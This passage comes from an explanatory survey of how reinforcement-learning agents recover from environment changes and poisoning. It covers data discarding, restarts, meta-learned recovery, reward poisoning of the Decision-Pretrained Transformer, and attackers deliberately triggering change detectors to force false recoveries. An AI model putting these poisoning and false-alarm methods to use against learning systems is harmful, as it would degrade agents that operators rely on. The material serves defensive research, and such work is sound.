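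| Change | Frames after the change | Continued training | Model reset | Old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data led to the fastest recovery in every run. The reset agents did badly at first because they had to relearn the dynamics, but they later caught up. In the later period after the motor change, the agents that discarded old data led the reset agents by 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, so Yang calls the result a tie. No agent got back to the return of about 900 achieved before the change.

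The evidence comes from one walking task, and all the runs started from the same trained agent. Yang also triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the detector triggered the response up to 1,000 frames late, and discarding data still beat continued training by 203 points in the later period. That lead matches the one in the table, so a short delay seems to make little difference.

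### Why old data can help or hurt

If gravity doubles, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state, so a model trained on data from before and after the change gets contradictory examples. If an agent keeps 150,000 old transitions, collects 30,000 new ones and samples uniformly from all of them, only a sixth of its examples come from the new environment.

The same thing happens to a robot that values the bridge at its average reward over all past crossings. After 1,000 crossings averaging 9, it needs another 1,500 averaging 4 before its estimate falls to 6. If it discarded the old crossings, its estimate would be close to 4 much sooner.

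Old data are useful when the change is mild. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that continued training recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data, much of which was still valid, levelled off at about 716.

Crossing the bridge is still the best choice at p = 0.85, so a robot that keeps its old data is right to go on crossing. If it keeps only 21 crossings from the changed bridge, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least five of them ended in a fall. Its estimate of the value of crossing would then be below 6, and it would wrongly switch to the detour. Yang suggests discarding more data after larger changes instead of always discarding the same amount.

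Old data may not be the only reason continued training failed. Yang's descriptions conflict on whether the agents with a reset model also discarded their old data. If they kept it, their recovery to about 440 means that an agent with a fresh model can recover despite outdated data.

Keeping the encoder makes sense if the dynamics have changed but the observations still mean the same thing. After an observation attack, the encoder may have learned from false data, so an operator would have less reason to keep it.

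### Restarting the whole learner

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) studies a more drastic response, in which the agent forgets everything and starts again. At regular intervals, the method inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random. Only the change detector uses the data from these episodes. If it finds a change in the rewards or transitions, the method resets the learner and the detector's records.

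The alternative is a sliding window, which ignores data older than a certain age. It needs no alarm, but an engineer has to choose its length, and the best length depends on how often the environment changes. A restart triggered by a detector doesn't require that knowledge, but the detector has to work. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the detector in MASTER, an earlier method, could not raise an alarm for at least the first 10¹⁹ episodes in their simplest experiments. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's bound on regret, and they believe the error can't be repaired.

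For an environment with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in T episodes, their method's regret is at most proportional to

√(S × A × H³ × N × T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Four times as many changes double the bound. The guarantee assumes that the changes are large enough and far enough apart to detect, and an attacker has every reason to violate that assumption. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines the same three parts, a detector, forced exploration and restarts, for bandit problems, which involve repeated choices like the one between the bridge and the detour. It reports consistent gains over other methods in nine settings.

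Restarting is wasteful if a saboteur keeps loosening and repairing the same planks, because the robot has to relearn both bridges each time. An agent that keeps a separate model for each set of conditions, like the one by Alegre and colleagues, could switch models instead.

### How often to update

An agent that retrains while it works also has to decide how long to train before it collects new data. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must reach a moving box. In ten seconds, the robot can observe the box ten times and train for one second after each observation, or observe it four times and train for three seconds after each. With ten observations, it can predict the box's position better than with four, but its policy is less well trained.

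Lee and colleagues compared training times of one to five units in simulation and found that four units worked best. The best training time depends on how fast the environment changes. In these tests, the dynamics stayed the same and the rewards changed in a smooth cycle that the agent could forecast, whereas an adversary's changes would probably be less predictable.

Constant updating isn't always best either. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that agents earned more reward in three simulated environments when they held their policy fixed for a while between updates. An agent that cannot know when a change will come may adjust too early or too late. Pauses would also give an operator time to check new data before it affects the policy, although the study did not test this.

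### Recovering from poisoned training

A policy trained in a poisoned environment needs to recover as soon as it enters the real one, usually with very little new data. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, propose a three-stage method for groups of agents whose environments have the same structure but differ in settings such as friction.

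During training, a central server builds a shared model of the dynamics and sends it to every agent. Each agent adjusts its copy using some of its own transitions, measures how well the adjusted copy predicts other transitions, and reports the error. The server then changes the shared model to reduce the average error after adjustment. This is a form of meta-learning, and it aims to produce a model that can adapt to any of the environments from a few examples.

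**Diagnosis.** Before deployment, the agent downloads the shared model and adjusts it using a few episodes from the real environment.

**Recovery.** The agent uses the adjusted model to imagine what would happen after different actions, and corrects its policy or plans its actions accordingly.

Xu and colleagues tested this with ten agents on the uneven grid from their earlier attacks. An agent with a poisoned policy recovered after two episodes in the real environment, even when half the agents had trained in poisoned environments. When all ten had, recovery was slightly slower and less complete. A simpler method, which averaged the agents' models, failed completely in that case because its shared model described only poisoned environments. The meta-learned model could still adapt to a new environment.

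In a second test, the agents learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 and then had to balance poles of length 0.1 to 0.9. With the shared model, agents that learned without planning came close to the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. Those that built a model from their own data alone did worse than agents that made no attempt to recover, because their models were inaccurate. Agents that planned with their models benefited even from one built from their own data, though less than from the shared one.

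The method assumes that the server is secure, and the agents trust whatever they download from it. An attacker who took over the server could mislead every agent during its recovery. The data from the real environment must also be genuine, so the method helps when the attacker poisoned the training but not when the attack continues during diagnosis.

### Retraining against new attackers

Sometimes the environment changes because an opponent gains new abilities. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studies an agent that defends a simulated company network. In the original task, the defender had a 95% chance of noticing each break-in. In the changed task, the attacker had a stealthy break-in that the defender noticed only 10% of the time, and the attacker could flood machines with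 traffic as a distraction.

Nobody knew the best way to use these abilities, so the researchers first trained an attacker, rewarding it for each stage of progress towards the network's critical server. They then retrained the defender against this attacker and two older ones. They measured attacker success as the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

| New abilities | Defender's reward before | Defender's reward after | Attacker success before | Attacker success after |
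|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 | −55.2 | 71% | 8% |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | 63% | 0% |

Retraining made the defender only slightly worse against the older attackers. Once it had adapted to both abilities, its reward was −21.2 against one of them, down from −14.9, and −18.8 against the other, down from −16.8.

Another attacker with both abilities, trained on the task's original reward, succeeded only 15% of the time against the same defender, so an operator who relied on it as the practice attacker would have greatly underestimated the danger. The results after retraining are also optimistic, because the test used the same attacker the defender had trained against. A new attacker trained against the retrained defender might find other weaknesses.

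### Fast learners are easier to steer

Fast adaptation helps an attacker as well as the agent. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward instead of a tenth of the way, it recovers from a long attack after one clean crossing instead of five. But the toll collector then needs two tampered crossings instead of nine to make the robot switch to the detour.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tested this danger on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which adapts by reading its own recent history. The attacker corrupted the rewards the agent saw on 40% of steps but did not change the dynamics. In a grid with two goals, DPT's true reward per episode fell from 307 to 144. The reward for natural policy gradient, a slower algorithm that had trained for 100 episodes, fell only from 242 to 229. However, its attacker had far less training,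 so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

In a simpler task with five options, DPT's regret rose from 11.5 to 59.4 under attack. The regret of Thompson sampling, a standard method that needs no pretraining, rose even more, from 8.7 to 94.3. Speed of adaptation therefore isn't the only thing that makes a learner vulnerable.

Training against attackers helped. In the grid, a version of DPT with this training scored 242 under an attack aimed at it. Without an attack it scored 267, about 13% below DPT's normal reward. In the task with five options, training against attackers that did not use the agent's history gave little protection against one that did.

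*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) provides similar evidence from image classifiers. Altering a few of the images from which a fast-adapting classifier learns a new task can greatly change its performance on other images. The reasoning in the bridge example suggests that an attacker could also exploit an agent's recovery by changing the dynamics, but neither study tested such an attack.

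### Provoking a false recovery

An attacker could also trigger the change detector deliberately, so that the agent discards good data. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) shows that false data can mislead a detector in this way. Li and Yu applied an existing method, designed to tolerate outliers, to daily air-pollution readings from Beijing. The method found two change points in the original data. After they altered some of the readings, it missed both and found only a false one in January 2020. Their own method found the original two change points in both the original and the altered data.

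Li and Yu prove that if an attacker controls a share ε of the readings, no method can reliably locate every jump in the average smaller than about 2√ε standard deviations. For ε = 0.04, that is about 0.4 standard deviations.

Their study did not involve a learning agent, but Yang's settings can be used to estimate the harm a false alarm could do. An attacker who raised the prediction error by 2.5 standard deviations for 500 frames would trigger Yang's detector, and the agent would then discard about 140,000 transitions. If the agent had stored one transition per frame, the attacker's share of its data would rise from 0.3% to 5%, because it would discard only genuine data and keep the recent tampered data. The result under mildly increased gravity, 716 instead of about 900, suggests how much an unnecessary loss of data can reduce performance.

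False alarms would also hurt an agent that restarts completely. When regret grows with the square root of time, three evenly spaced restarts in an unchanged environment double the total regret, and 99 restarts increase it tenfold. A detector that loses its records at each restart is less able to detect a real attack soon afterwards.

Moving old data to a protected archive instead of deleting them is a sensible precaution. The operator can then retrain a copy of the agent on the recent data while the original policy or a fallback stays in control. If independent measurements show that the environment has not changed, the operator discards the copy and restores the archived data. This takes longer than automatic recovery, and nobody appears to have measured how well it works against an attacker who deliberately triggers alarms.

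### Deploying only when the evidence is good enough

Before the new policy takes over, the operator needs a rule for deciding whether it is ready. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calculates a cautious estimate of the policy's return and deploys the policy only if this estimate reaches a required minimum. Otherwise the agent abstains, which means that it uses the fallback. The cautious estimate is

predicted return − √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation of the prediction,

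where α is the accepted probability that the true return is lower. At α = 0.1, the square root is 3. With a predicted return of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.75, so the agent deploys the policy if the required minimum is 0.70. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimate is only 0.66, and it abstains.

The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the mean and standard deviation come from the agent's own model, so the guarantee no longer holds if that model is wrong. In simulations with faults of unfamiliar severity, the true return was below the cautious estimate 27% of the time, compared with 29% without the check that stops random noise from counting as evidence of damage. The check also raised the abstention rate from 15% to 64%. An agent that always abstained would never break a guarantee, so the paper recommends reporting abstentions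 and actual returns together.

Abstention limits how far false data can steer an agent, because a new policy cannot take over until it passes the test. The test therefore needs data that the attacker doesn't control. But the attacker may want the agent to abstain. If the toll collector can trigger an alarm when the bridge is safe, the robot falls back to the detour and pays the toll. An operator should check who benefits from the fallback, and inspect the planks soon after an alarm so that a false one doesn't keep the robot on the detour for long.
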